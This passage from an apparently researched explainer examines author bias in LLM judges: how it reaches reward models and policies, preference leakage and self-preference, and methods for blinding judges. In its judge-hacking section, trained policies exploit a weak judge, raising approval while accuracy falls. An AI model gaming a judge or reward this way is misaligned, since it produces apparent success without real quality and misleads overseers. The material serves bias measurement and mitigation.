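The competence effect of 0.18 is about a third of that. The comparison is rough because one figure comes from ratings in an experiment and the other from disputes in real work, but it suggests that seniority bias could account for a substantial part of the difference, though not most of it.

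As with the prestige audits, these results can't show whether people or models are more biased. LLM judges often leave a label out of their stated reasons, and people make similar omissions. In an eye-tracking study by Ford and colleagues (2019), all the programmers looked at the author's profile picture on pull requests, but only 2% reported doing so.

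## Can author bias enter reward models and training?

When developers train a model on a judge's verdicts, bias in those verdicts can affect everything the model later writes, whereas a biased code review affects only one patch.

Author bias can pass from a judge's labels to the reward model fitted to them, and then to the policy, the model that developers train on the reward. Most reward models receive only a prompt and an answer, without information about the author. An author's name can sway the labels, but these reward models can learn that bias only through traces of the author in the text.

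Researchers have tested some of the steps by which author bias could enter reward models and training, mostly with cues other than authorship. Reward models react to statements about who is speaking and, more weakly, to particular models' styles. No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a policy against a judge with a measured author bias and then checks what the policy learned.

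### From a 60–40 split to a habit

Suppose a judge adds 0.4 to the log-odds of any answer by author X. When X and Y have written equally good answers, the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(X beats Y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)) ≈ 0.60

so X wins 60 of every 100 comparisons that should split evenly. The reward model has to account for these labels from the text alone. Say that X uses bullet points in 80% of answers and Y in 30%. Then only X's answer has them in 56% of pairs (0.8 × 0.7), and only Y's does in 6% (0.3 × 0.2). In those pairs, the answer with bullet points wins this share of the time:

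(0.56 × 0.60 + 0.06 × 0.40) / 0.62 ≈ 0.58

A reward model that scored answers only on bullet points would give them a bonus of ln(0.58 / 0.42) ≈ 0.32, which is most of X's bonus. If the names had been assigned to answers at random, no feature of the text would correlate with X's name, and the judge's bias would only add noise to the labels.

The policy can earn the 0.32 too, by using bullet points. Training often includes a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the starting model. At the optimum, a reward of *r* for a trait multiplies the odds of that trait by e^(*r*/β). With β = 0.1, a reward of 0.32 multiplies the odds by about 25, so a policy that began with bullet points in 30% of its answers would end with them in 91%. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but a slight bias in the verdicts can still make a trait much more common in the policy's answers.

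The result is different when a judge scores the policy's answers directly. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the policy writes several answers to one prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. All the answers have the same author. If a label such as "written by Claude" adds half a point to each, the average also rises by half a point and the policy learns nothing from the label. A judge's preference for a certain style does not cancel out, because some answers show more of that style than others. A label's effect would also not cancel out completely if it varied between texts, as Popov found it did with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

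### Reward models and the person speaking

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put an author cue directly into the text. They trained reward models on public preference data, including comments from Reddit's legal advice forum, where upvotes showed which of two comments people preferred. They then gave a model the same comment twice, with a different statement in front of each copy. A reward model built on Llama 2 7B chose as follows:

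| Statement before one copy | Before the other copy | First copy wins |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a woman." | None | 98.8% |
| "I am a man." | None | 93.0% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 90.5% |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | 79.4% |

The second row works as a rough placebo. Much of the preference for a woman's comment over an unmarked one may be a preference for any personal introduction, so the third row is better evidence about gender. These percentages show how consistently the model preferred one comment, not how strongly. A test with two different comments gives a better idea of the strength of the effect. The model normally picked the better comment 79% of the time. Putting "I am a woman." before the worse comment lowered its accuracy by 18 percentage points, while "I am a man." lowered it by 3.7.

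The preference seems to come from the training data. The underlying language models preferred different statements before training, but they all favoured "I am a woman" after training on the Reddit data. Models trained on Anthropic's preference data, whose answers are machine-written, preferred answers with no statement. Kumar and colleagues reduced the problem by adding three copies of each training pair, with randomly chosen statements and the original preference label. This made the statements useless for predicting the label, and the reward model lost little accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

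Few answers in real training data begin this way, so style is a likelier route. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how probable each of 4,800 answers was under one language model compared with nine others, then tested whether five reward models scored answers more typical of that model higher or lower. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but for some language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Squared, these larger correlations account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward models ranked answers.

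Fein and colleagues call this contamination, but their analysis did not control for answer quality. If one model's typical phrasing tends to appear in better answers, a fair reward model's scores would also correlate with that phrasing.

### When the author decides the label

One method of building preference data labels answers solely by their author. Developers have a larger and a smaller model answer each prompt and always mark the larger model's answer as preferred, without using a judge. The rule is reasonable because the larger model usually writes better answers, but it also makes every habit of that model a clue to the label.

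Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how good a clue. If a stylistic trait appears in a share *p*₁ of the larger model's answers and *p*₂ of the smaller one's, then guessing the label from the trait alone succeeds with probability

½ + ½ |*p*₁ − *p*₂|

If one author uses bullet points 80% of the time and the other 30%, that figure is 75%. Under the judge with the 60–40 lean, it would be only 55%. More data does not help, because every new pair has the same two authors.

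Curci and colleagues then used DPO to train six models on the same prompts with two kinds of preference data. All six improved on average across the benchmarks when the data consisted of answers from many models, ranked by a judge. When Qwen3-4B's answers were always labeled as better than Qwen3-0.6B's, three models got worse and the others gained little or nothing. A seventh model, OLMo2-1B, gained 4.8 percentage points from the judged data but lost 0.1 on average when trained on data from single model pairs.

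The two kinds of data differ in both the number of authors and the use of a judge, so this comparison alone can't show that style caused the loss. But adding more authors while keeping the size rule recovered part of the loss for most of the models, which supports the explanation that the policies had been learning one author's habits.

### What a policy picks up from a biased reward

Policies do exploit a judge's weak points. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems, rewarding them when a judge that could not see the correct answer approved their solutions. Training with a 3-billion-parameter judge raised the share of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's test answers that the judge accepted from 69% to 90%, while the policy's accuracy went from 61% to 59%. Rewarding correct answers instead, with the same training recipe, raised accuracy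 by about 5 points. One solution that a larger judge accepted was right at every step until the last, where it added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

Bias in preference labels can also pass through a reward model into the policy trained with it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started with preferences between job recommendations and flipped increasing shares of them towards gender stereotypes. They fitted reward models to these labels, then trained policies on the answers those models selected. With ordinary reward models, the more labels they had flipped, the more often the policy recommended stereotypical jobs. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training.

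Policies changed little when the reward was instead a weighted sum of scores on separate written criteria. One criterion covered unequal treatment of men and women, but none could represent a preference for the stereotype, so the reward model could hardly learn one. Leaving an author's stylistic habits out of the criteria might limit author bias in the same way, though habits that affect a listed criterion, such as clarity, could still affect the reward.

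In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the race or gender of a person in the prompt, rather than the author of the answer, and had a reward model score identical responses to both versions. Scores averaged 0.24 points higher when the prompt used "white" rather than "black", and also 0.24 points higher when it described a man rather than a woman.

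This constant difference does no harm in GRPO, which compares only answers to the same prompt. But a response also scored higher under the version of the prompt it was written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. Training on that bonus can lead a policy to treat the two people differently. After 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO, the policy was more helpful, but it also made more unequal yes-or-no decisions about people who differed only in race or gender.

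The most successful remedy works on pairs of prompts for which the difference should not matter:

1. The policy answers both versions, for example one about a female patient and one about a male patient.
2. A program swaps the gendered words in the second set of answers, so that both sets describe a woman.
3. The reward model scores both sets under the female prompt. Training penalises the squared difference between their average rewards.
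4. The same comparison is made under the male prompt, with the words swapped the other way.

Both sets need to be scored under the same prompt because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on differences between the answers' rewards. Adding 5 to every reward for one prompt would leave all the predicted choices unchanged, so average rewards for different prompts are not comparable.

Of the five training methods compared, this one produced the most even-handed open-ended answers, as scored by three LLM judges, and its rewards on new prompts were about as high as those from ordinary training. It slowed the growth of bias but did not stop it. Adapting it to authorship would be hard unless the cue was an explicit statement of who wrote the text, because a word list that can turn "she" into "he" cannot turn one model's writing style into another's while keeping the content.

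A judge's preference can reach a policy even through text that appears meaningless. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), policies wrote only numbers or invented syllables, and the reward was the probability that a judge with a favourite animal assigned to that text. The policy's preference moved towards that animal in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, roughly a 7% change in the likelihood of one animal's name relative to another's, and Kim and Choi detected none when the judge came from a different model family.

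In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect using only preference labels on pairs of number sequences, and in some cases a second round of training strengthened it. They chose the labels by subtracting a neutral judge's scores from the biased judge's, which isolates the preference much more cleanly than an ordinary verdict does. The preference was for an animal, not an author, but developers who use a judge from the policy's own model family are using the setup in which such transfer is best documented.

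### Preference leakage

Training a model on data written by a judge, or by a model related to the judge, can also lead the judge to favour the trained model. This effect is called preference leakage. The trained model is a different author, but it has picked up patterns that the judge prefers.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, then had the three teachers judge contests between the resulting students. For each student, they calculated

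excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

where the average is over the two teachers whose students are competing. If GPT-4o gives its student 60% of the wins and Gemini gives that student 40%, the excess is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. The leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses:

| Teachers whose students competed | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
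|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that most of these judges strongly favour their own students. But a vote against one student counts as a vote for the other, so the score shows only that two judges have different preferences, not which one is biased. Every large score involves Gemini, so the results could reflect a difference in taste between Gemini and the other two judges.

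Further tests with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini show that leakage depends on how closely the judge is related to the teacher and on the training method. The leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when models closely related to the teachers did the judging, and to 2.8% with more distantly related ones. It was only 5.2% when the teachers chose between pairs of answers for DPO instead of writing the training answers. A judge's preferences therefore seem to carry over much less through its labels than through its own writing. Part of the 5.2% is also intended, since training a model on a judge's choices is supposed to produce answers that the judge prefers.

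The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the task correctly identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. In a test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style. Style therefore appears to account for much of the effect, without the judge needing to know whose student it is grading.

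Newer studies, including one by Awuni and colleagues, have mostly measured how much judges favour models from their own family, without training a student model on the judge's answers for the test. This favour can be slight, and some judges show none. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points more than the other judges did, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on those from its own family.

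*CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models, keeps family preference out of its rankings by never letting a judge score a model from the same developer. That rule would not prevent GPT-4o from favouring a Mistral model that had learned from GPT-4o's answers. Preventing that would require knowing what the Mistral model was trained on, and most developers do not disclose their training data.

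## When should the author be hidden from a judge, and how?

An author's record can be useful evidence even when a judge can inspect the work, because no reviewer finds every fault. Suppose a code reviewer catches 70% of bugs and never raises a false alarm. Author A ships a bug in 10% of patches and author B in 30%. If *p* is the author's bug rate, the chance that a patch still contains a bug after a clean review is

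P(bug | clean review) = 0.3*p* / (0.3*p* + 1 − *p*)

This gives 0.03/0.93, or about 3%, for A and 0.09/0.79, or about 11%, for B.

Suppose further testing takes six minutes and a missed bug wastes two hours. Testing is worthwhile when the risk of a bug is above 5%, so the team should test B's patch and merge A's without further testing. If the team didn't know who wrote each patch, and A and B had submitted equal numbers, every patch that passed review would have about a 7% risk. The team would test them all, and testing A's would take more time than it saved.

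Hiding the author from the whole team therefore has a drawback that hiding the author from only the reviewer need not have, because the formula does not use the reviewer's opinion of the author.

### A blind verdict first, the record second

The formula needs only the reviewer's verdict, the share of bugs the reviewer misses, and the author's bug rate. A separate program can combine them after the reviewer finishes.

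If the reviewer sees the name, the 70% catch rate may no longer hold for both authors. Suppose the reviewer trusts A and skims, catching 40% of A's bugs, but reads B's code closely and catches 90%. After a clean review, the risk is now about 6% for A and 4% for B, so a team that tests only B's patches is testing the less risky ones. If the reviewer also marks B's work down because of B's reputation, and the team then applies B's record, the team counts the same evidence twice.

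The name may also be wrong. The judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* responded to false labels as strongly as to true ones. A program that looks up the account behind a submission is harder to fool than a judge that reads a line of text. Even when the name is correct, the judge applies its own opinion of the author, which may not match the author's record. The code reviewers, for example, disagreed about which models to trust, so they can't all have been right.

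Records also have weaknesses. If 3 of an author's first 10 patches contained bugs, the author's true bug rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and a new version of a model has no record at all. But a program can explicitly account for that uncertainty, whereas nobody can tell how much weight a judge gave to a name.

Human peer review offers a precedent. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) describes a theoretical computer science conference, ITCS 2023, that hid authors' names until each reviewer had submitted a first review. It then revealed the names and let reviewers revise. Most of the 200 survey respondents favoured some form of anonymity, though they found conflicts of interest harder to detect. Software can avoid that difficulty by using the hidden name to keep a judge from evaluating its own model family's work. It can also lock the first verdict so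 that any change after the reveal is visible.

A judge may still need to know about the author when it cannot inspect the work.

### Blinding a judge step by step

Suppose an AI agent submits the patch that caps retries at five. The patch comes from the agent's own account, on a branch with the agent's name in it, and an earlier reviewer has already scored it. A developer could blind the next judge as follows:

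1. **Remove names and submitter fields.** These include the account name, the co-author line, links to the agent's website and any comment in which the agent names itself. Keep them in a log that the judge cannot open.
2. **Neutralise file and branch names.** Use the same plain name for every submission, because some judges give higher marks to a file with any name on it.
3. **Assign a random identifier.** The software uses it to match the verdict to the author afterwards.
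4. **Move the work into a fresh context.** Put the patch in the user's turn of a new conversation, even if the judge wrote it.
5. **Remove earlier scores.** Verdicts, attempt numbers and notes about revisions should go too.
6. **Test whether the judge can still guess the author.** Ask in a separate conversation, so that the question does not affect the verdict.

The fourth step matters most when an agent reviews its own work, because Khullar and colleagues found that which conversation turn the work appeared in affected judgments much more than a statement of who wrote it.

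When several models work together, names can pass from one model to another. *From Safety Risk to Design Principle* (2026) describes a system in which models argue about a text and a supervisor decides. The system removes model names from the supervisor's input, from the fact-checker's output and from the first-round arguments that each model reads in the second round. The logs keep the names, and the software restores them after recording the decision.

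Less obvious details can also identify an author. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 1,602 attempts by AI agents to carry out scientists' real requests. The researchers replaced folder names with coded identifiers and redacted the names of models and companies. They also withheld the cost per token, because a price can reveal the vendor.

Even so, the judges disagreed about the winner. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, 0.42 points out of 10 ahead of Claude Opus 5, but Sol was also one of the judges, and the other two ranked Opus first. Sol scored Opus 1.8 points lower than they did. Sol was the strictest judge, which explains some of that gap, but being equally strict with every model would not have changed the order. Brueckner and colleagues note that their blinding does not hide writing style, and they treat first place as unresolved.

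The guessing test in step 6 needs a sensible baseline. If four agents have each written 100 of 400 patches, a judge that guesses at random will name the right agent about 100 times, and will get 117 or more right only about 3% of the time. Real workloads are less evenly split. In the pull requests that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb counted, a reviewer that always answered "my own product" would have been right 84% of the time without reading any code.

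A judge that can't identify the author in a test may still prefer a familiar style. Some judges will succeed, since the newest models recognise the company behind a text almost perfectly. Popov adds that favourite words, rhythm and invisible watermarks are harder to remove than metadata.

### Why earlier scores should go

An earlier score can pass on the opinion of a judge that saw the author's name, even though the score doesn't include the name. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* measured how strongly a previous score affects later verdicts. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, they saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark.

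Seven of the eight judges then gave lower scores. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average score fell by 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B's scores hardly changed. The average effect was 0.05 points on code reviews and about 0.3 on summaries, stories and factual answers.

The size of the earlier score can matter little. On one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1's average score fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 when it saw a block containing an earlier score and the attempt number. The first digit of its score was then almost always 4, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The attempt number may have contributed, because the experiment always added the two together, so it is safer to remove the whole block than just the score.

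The same study used 441 marketing messages that people had checked for compliance with a platform's rules. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11% when it could see the label.

Telling the judge to ignore the information worked in one test but not in another. In the first, a warning eliminated the average loss of accuracy on messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. In the second, GPT-4.1's score for a summary fell by 0.46 points with a warning and 0.43 without one. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the fall to 0.63 points.

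### Disguising the style

A judge still sees the author's prose after names are removed. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested whether small changes to the wording would reduce self-preference. Models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and gave a short reason for each answer. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's. The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right and the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

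They concentrated on pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, replaced two words in that answer with synonyms. All five main judges then chose the rival's correct answer more often, as did four additional ones:

| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong: original | After the swap | Recognised its own answer, all pairs: original | After the swap |
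|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

A two-word change produced a gain of 3 to 7 percentage points, but three of these four judges still backed their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

Mahbub and Feng attribute the gain to weaker self-recognition. The table only loosely supports this, because Mistral gained the most even though it almost never recognised its own answers, before or after the swap. The new words may also have made the answer less predictable to the judge, which would fit the familiarity account. Lower quality is a less likely explanation, because the swap affected judgments much less when the altered answer came from another model, and human raters who compared 500 answers before and after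 the swap found no difference in quality.

The swap can also turn a judge away from its own answer when that answer is right. Across all pairs with one right answer, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, one of the strongest judges in the study. A strong model is usually right when it disagrees with a weaker one, so the swap can overturn more of its correct verdicts.

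Heavier rewriting increased self-preference. Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its rival's answer so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but the judges recognised their own answers more often and made more mistakes in favour of those answers. The judges could still tell the answers apart by which one they agreed with. The paraphrase may also have weakened the rival's argument, since the human quality check focused on the synonym swaps.

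It may matter which model does the rewriting. When Li and colleagues had a different model remove the style from student models' answers, the measured preference leakage fell by about half. But rewriting that preserves an answer's meaning can't hide a conclusion the judge shares.

### What rewriting does to code

Mahbub and Feng also had another model restyle short Python programs written by two Llama models, for instance by replacing a loop with a more compact expression, while leaving the comments alone. When the judge's own program was wrong and the rival's was right, restyling the judge's program raised the judge's accuracy or left it unchanged against all six rivals. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy against GPT-4o rose from 39% to 50%. Self-recognition fell in most comparisons.

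About 2% of the restyled programs gave different outputs from the originals on the available tests, and the researchers discarded them. Losing so few programs matters little in an experiment, but changing the behaviour of 2% of programs would be a serious problem in a company's review system. If the same rate held at Anthropic, which merges more than 30,000 changes a day, rewriting would alter the behaviour of about 600 of them. The tests would also miss any change in behaviour they didn't cover.

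The more serious problem is that the judge reviews a different program from the one the company ships. Suppose the retry patch has a bug that resets its counter inside the loop, and the rewriting model inadvertently fixes it while tidying the code. The judge approves the rewritten version, but the original still retries forever. If the rewrite instead added a bug, the judge would reject a sound patch. Rewriting also prevents the judge from assessing the original's variable names and readability, which are part of code review.

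Restyling is therefore better for comparing models on a benchmark than for deciding what to merge. An automatic formatter is safer for merging because it standardises spacing and line breaks without changing what the program does. It hides less of the author's style, but the judge sees the code that will run.

### Debates without names

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own before a vote. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tests the effect of removing the labels that mark which answer is a model's own. The usual prompt introduces one answer as "your most recent opinion" and the rest as other agents' opinions. The anonymous version labels the answers "Agent Opinion 1" and "Agent Opinion 2" and puts them in random order.

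When an agent and its peer disagreed, the researchers counted how often the agent adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). In their model of the debate, the gap has two parts:

conformity − obstinacy = [(*a*_peer − *a*_self) + (*w*_peer − *w*_self)] / total

Here *a* is how strongly the agent already believed each answer, and *w* is the extra weight it gives an answer because of who gave it. The total is the sum of the agent's beliefs in every possible answer after the update. If all the agents are copies of one model, the differences in belief should cancel out on average. Any remaining gap is then due to identity, and anonymity should remove it.

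When answers in a debate were labelled by author, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements on medical exam questions and kept its own in 19.2%, a gap of 60.8 percentage points. Without labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%, a gap of 2.4 points. Labels increased this gap in 18 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, so the agents mostly deferred to others instead of favouring themselves. Many judges do favour their own answers, and the difference is perhaps because an agent in a debate is revising an answer, not scoring one.

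Choi and colleagues overstate their results when they say that anonymity eliminates identity bias. For Llama 3.1 8B on the medical questions, the gap went from +0.151 to −0.157, almost the same size in the other direction. The usual prompt also always puts the agent's own answer first, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the order. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that the same text had a substantially different influence on a model when they attributed it to that model instead of another agent.

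Anonymity reduced harmful answer changes more than helpful ones. On the medical questions, it made Qwen2.5-32B switch from a right answer to a peer's wrong one 64% less often, and from a wrong answer to a peer's right one 15% less often.

Hiding names could also hide real expertise, so Choi and colleagues also gave the agents roles. When the labels were visible, agents adopted the answer of an agent playing a doctor in 52% of disagreements and a general assistant's answer in 64%. Hiding the labels reduced both figures by a third. But the doctor and the assistant were about equally accurate when they worked alone, so the labels didn't reflect a real difference in skill. Choi and colleagues accept that identity can be useful when it does.

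Hiding the author may reduce biased revisions without improving the work. *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026) tested anonymity in debates about cleaning tables of data, in which one copy of Claude Sonnet 4 proposed changes and another criticised them. On 50 tasks, 89.8% of table cells were right with anonymity and 91.5% without it. The difference was not significant, and the true effect of anonymity could be anything from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 3. Anonymity did change the critic's tone. When addressing "the Generator", the critic called the work "mostly sound", but with anonymity it objected outright to a step that used a column missing from the data.

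### Google's anonymous code reviews

The largest practical test of hiding authors comes from people. In 2019, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2021), in *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, gave Google engineers a browser extension that removed authors' names from the review tool and from emails. In all, 300 engineers completed 5,217 reviews with it, and a control group reviewed as usual. After approving each change, the engineers tried to name its author:

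| | Ordinary reviews | Readability reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 77% | 5% |
| Uncertain | 21% | 95% |
| Wrong guess | 2% | Under 1% |

In a readability review, an engineer from a company-wide queue checks that a change follows good practice in its programming language. Most ordinary reviews go to a teammate, who often knows who is working on what. Reviewers most often identified the author from the part of the code being changed or the nature of the change, including its programming style. The next most common clue was direct contact with the author.

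Reviewers guess the author's identity less often when they don't work with the author. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2017) found no correct guess in 74% to 90% of reviews at three software conferences. An LLM judge that sees only a diff in a new conversation is closer to the readability reviewer than to the teammate, because it has no information about who is working on what. But it may be far better than either at recognising an author's style, so neither figure predicts how often it would guess correctly.

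Anonymity did little measurable harm. Active reviewing time did not differ significantly between the groups, although 36% of the engineers who used the extension thought it had slowed them down. Engineers later had to undo reviewed changes no more often during the experiment than before or after it. When asked for the main benefit, a third of respondents said they had reviewed more thoroughly because they couldn't rely on the author's expertise. Slightly more named no benefit or were unsure. One respondent wrote that not knowing whether the author was an expert "made me pay more attention to the content".

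The experiment measured only whether people thought reviews were fairer, not whether bias fell. Of the reviewers who used the extension, 31% thought reviews were fairer and 1% thought they were less fair. The developers who wrote ordinary changes had not been told about the experiment and noticed no difference.

The main drawback was missing context, such as why the author had made the change or how urgent it was. Reviewers could reveal the name with a button, but did so in only about 1% of reviews. Sometimes they needed the name because permission depended on who the author was. In one case, an author was adding themselves to the list of people who control a piece of code, and the extension had redacted the name the reviewer needed to check.

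Murphy-Hill and colleagues recommend keeping such a button, showing the author's time zone, and revealing the name once the reviewer has approved the change. They suggest starting anonymous review with changes for which the reviewer has little background knowledge, such as contributions from newcomers to open-source projects. An automated pipeline could check permissions in a separate program, which would remove one reason to show the judge the name.

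## What helps when the author cannot be hidden?

Some author cues remain after blinding. A paper may cite its authors' earlier work throughout, and a judge may recognise a model's prose without seeing a name. The developer then has to leave the cue in place and limit its effect on the verdict.

### Telling the judge to ignore the author

The easiest remedy is to tell the judge in the prompt to disregard who made the work. No published audit seems to compare the label effect with and without this instruction, but evidence from similar problems is discouraging.

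The closest test, *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), concerns self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and three other models decided which summaries were better. A prompt reminding Llama of self-preference bias corrected none of the verdicts in which it had wrongly chosen its own summary. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small, old model, and a newer judge might follow the reminder better.

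*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had two models grade answers in maths, programming and essay writing. The prompt told them not to penalise grammar, spelling or informal language. This may have helped a little, but writing style still affected their marks, with medium to very large effects. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) tried several prompting methods against demographic bias, and none reduced it consistently across models, tasks and groups.

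Asking for stricter grading doesn't solve the problem either. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, putting "GPT-2:" before an answer lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by an average of 0.38 points on a 1–10 scale, while "GPT-4:" hardly changed it. Across the cues tested, unfavourable ones had larger effects than favourable ones, whether or not the prompt demanded strict scoring or step-by-step reasoning.

A developer who adds an instruction anyway should test it by swapping the source labels and checking whether the verdicts still change. Reading the judge's explanations isn't enough, because Marioriyad and colleagues found that judges rarely mention the source labels that sway them. The swap would also show whether the instruction overcorrects, making the judge favour the author it used to mark down.

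### Scoring every item under every label

A developer who controls the label can have the judge score each item under all the labels and average the results. Here are invented scores for three patches:

| Patch | Real author | Labelled "senior engineer" | Labelled "AI agent" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI agent | 7.0 | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| B | Senior engineer | 6.6 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| C | AI agent | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.2 |

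With true labels, patches A, B and C score 6.2, 6.6 and 6.4, so B ranks first and A last. Averaging each patch's scores under both labels puts A first and C last. These averages are fair in that the real author doesn't affect them, since every patch gets both labels.

A fixed correction would not have worked. Patches score 0.33 points higher on average with the engineer label than with the AI label, but adding 0.33 to the scores of the two AI-written patches would put C first, because the AI label had already raised C's score. Popov found with Claude Sonnet 5.5 that real label effects can vary this much between texts.

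The average is still not the score that an unlabelled patch would get. If *q* is an item's unlabelled score and *e*(*L*) is the effect of label *L* on that item, then

average score = *q* + average of *e*(*L*) over the labels used

The second term is zero only if the labels' effects cancel out. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, averaging the "own" and "other" conditions would leave DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores 0.27 points above its unlabelled scores and Llama 4 Maverick's 0.29 points below. A pass mark chosen for unlabelled work would therefore be too easy to reach with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and too hard with Llama 4 Maverick. The second term can also differ between items, so a patch whose score rises under every label keeps that advantage after averaging.

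The number of calls is the number of items times the number of labels times the number of repeats. Popov's second study used eight labels and 12 repeats, and its 25,920 calls cost $47.66. At that price, scoring a text three times under each of two labels costs about a cent. But his texts were short and the judges output only a number. Judging a whole code repository costs far more.

A pairwise judge has to see both labellings in both orders, so that position bias cancels out too. That takes four calls per pair.

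Anyone who can swap an author label can usually delete it, which takes one call to the judge instead of several. Averaging the judge's scores across different labels is more useful when the software requires an author's name or when a blank would look suspicious. This does not correct for writing style, which stays the same under every label.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

Another common remedy is to let several judges vote. This works well if they make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues, in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, modelled what happens when the mistakes coincide. Let *p* be the judge's overall accuracy and *ρ* the correlation between the errors of two votes on the same item. Each item has its own probability *q* of receiving a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution:

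*q* ~ Beta(*ps*, (1 − *p*)*s*), where *s* = 1/*ρ* − 1

If *ρ* is close to 1, *q* is close to 0 or 1 for most items. The judge then nearly always gets an item right or nearly always gets it wrong, and further votes add little. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the model gives these accuracies for a majority vote:

| Votes | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
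| 3 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.6% |

A correlation of 0.7 is realistic. When Yang and colleagues asked the same judge repeatedly about LLMBar, a set of comparisons in which the worse answer is superficially attractive, they estimated correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. The beta-binomial model's predictions of the juries' accuracy were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, while predictions that assumed independence were off by 7.8. Juries made up of different models also did worse than they would have if their members had judged independently.

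Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a mixed panel is worth. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

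effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would count as only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%, though a developer without the answers wouldn't know which member was best. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Some of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human majority.

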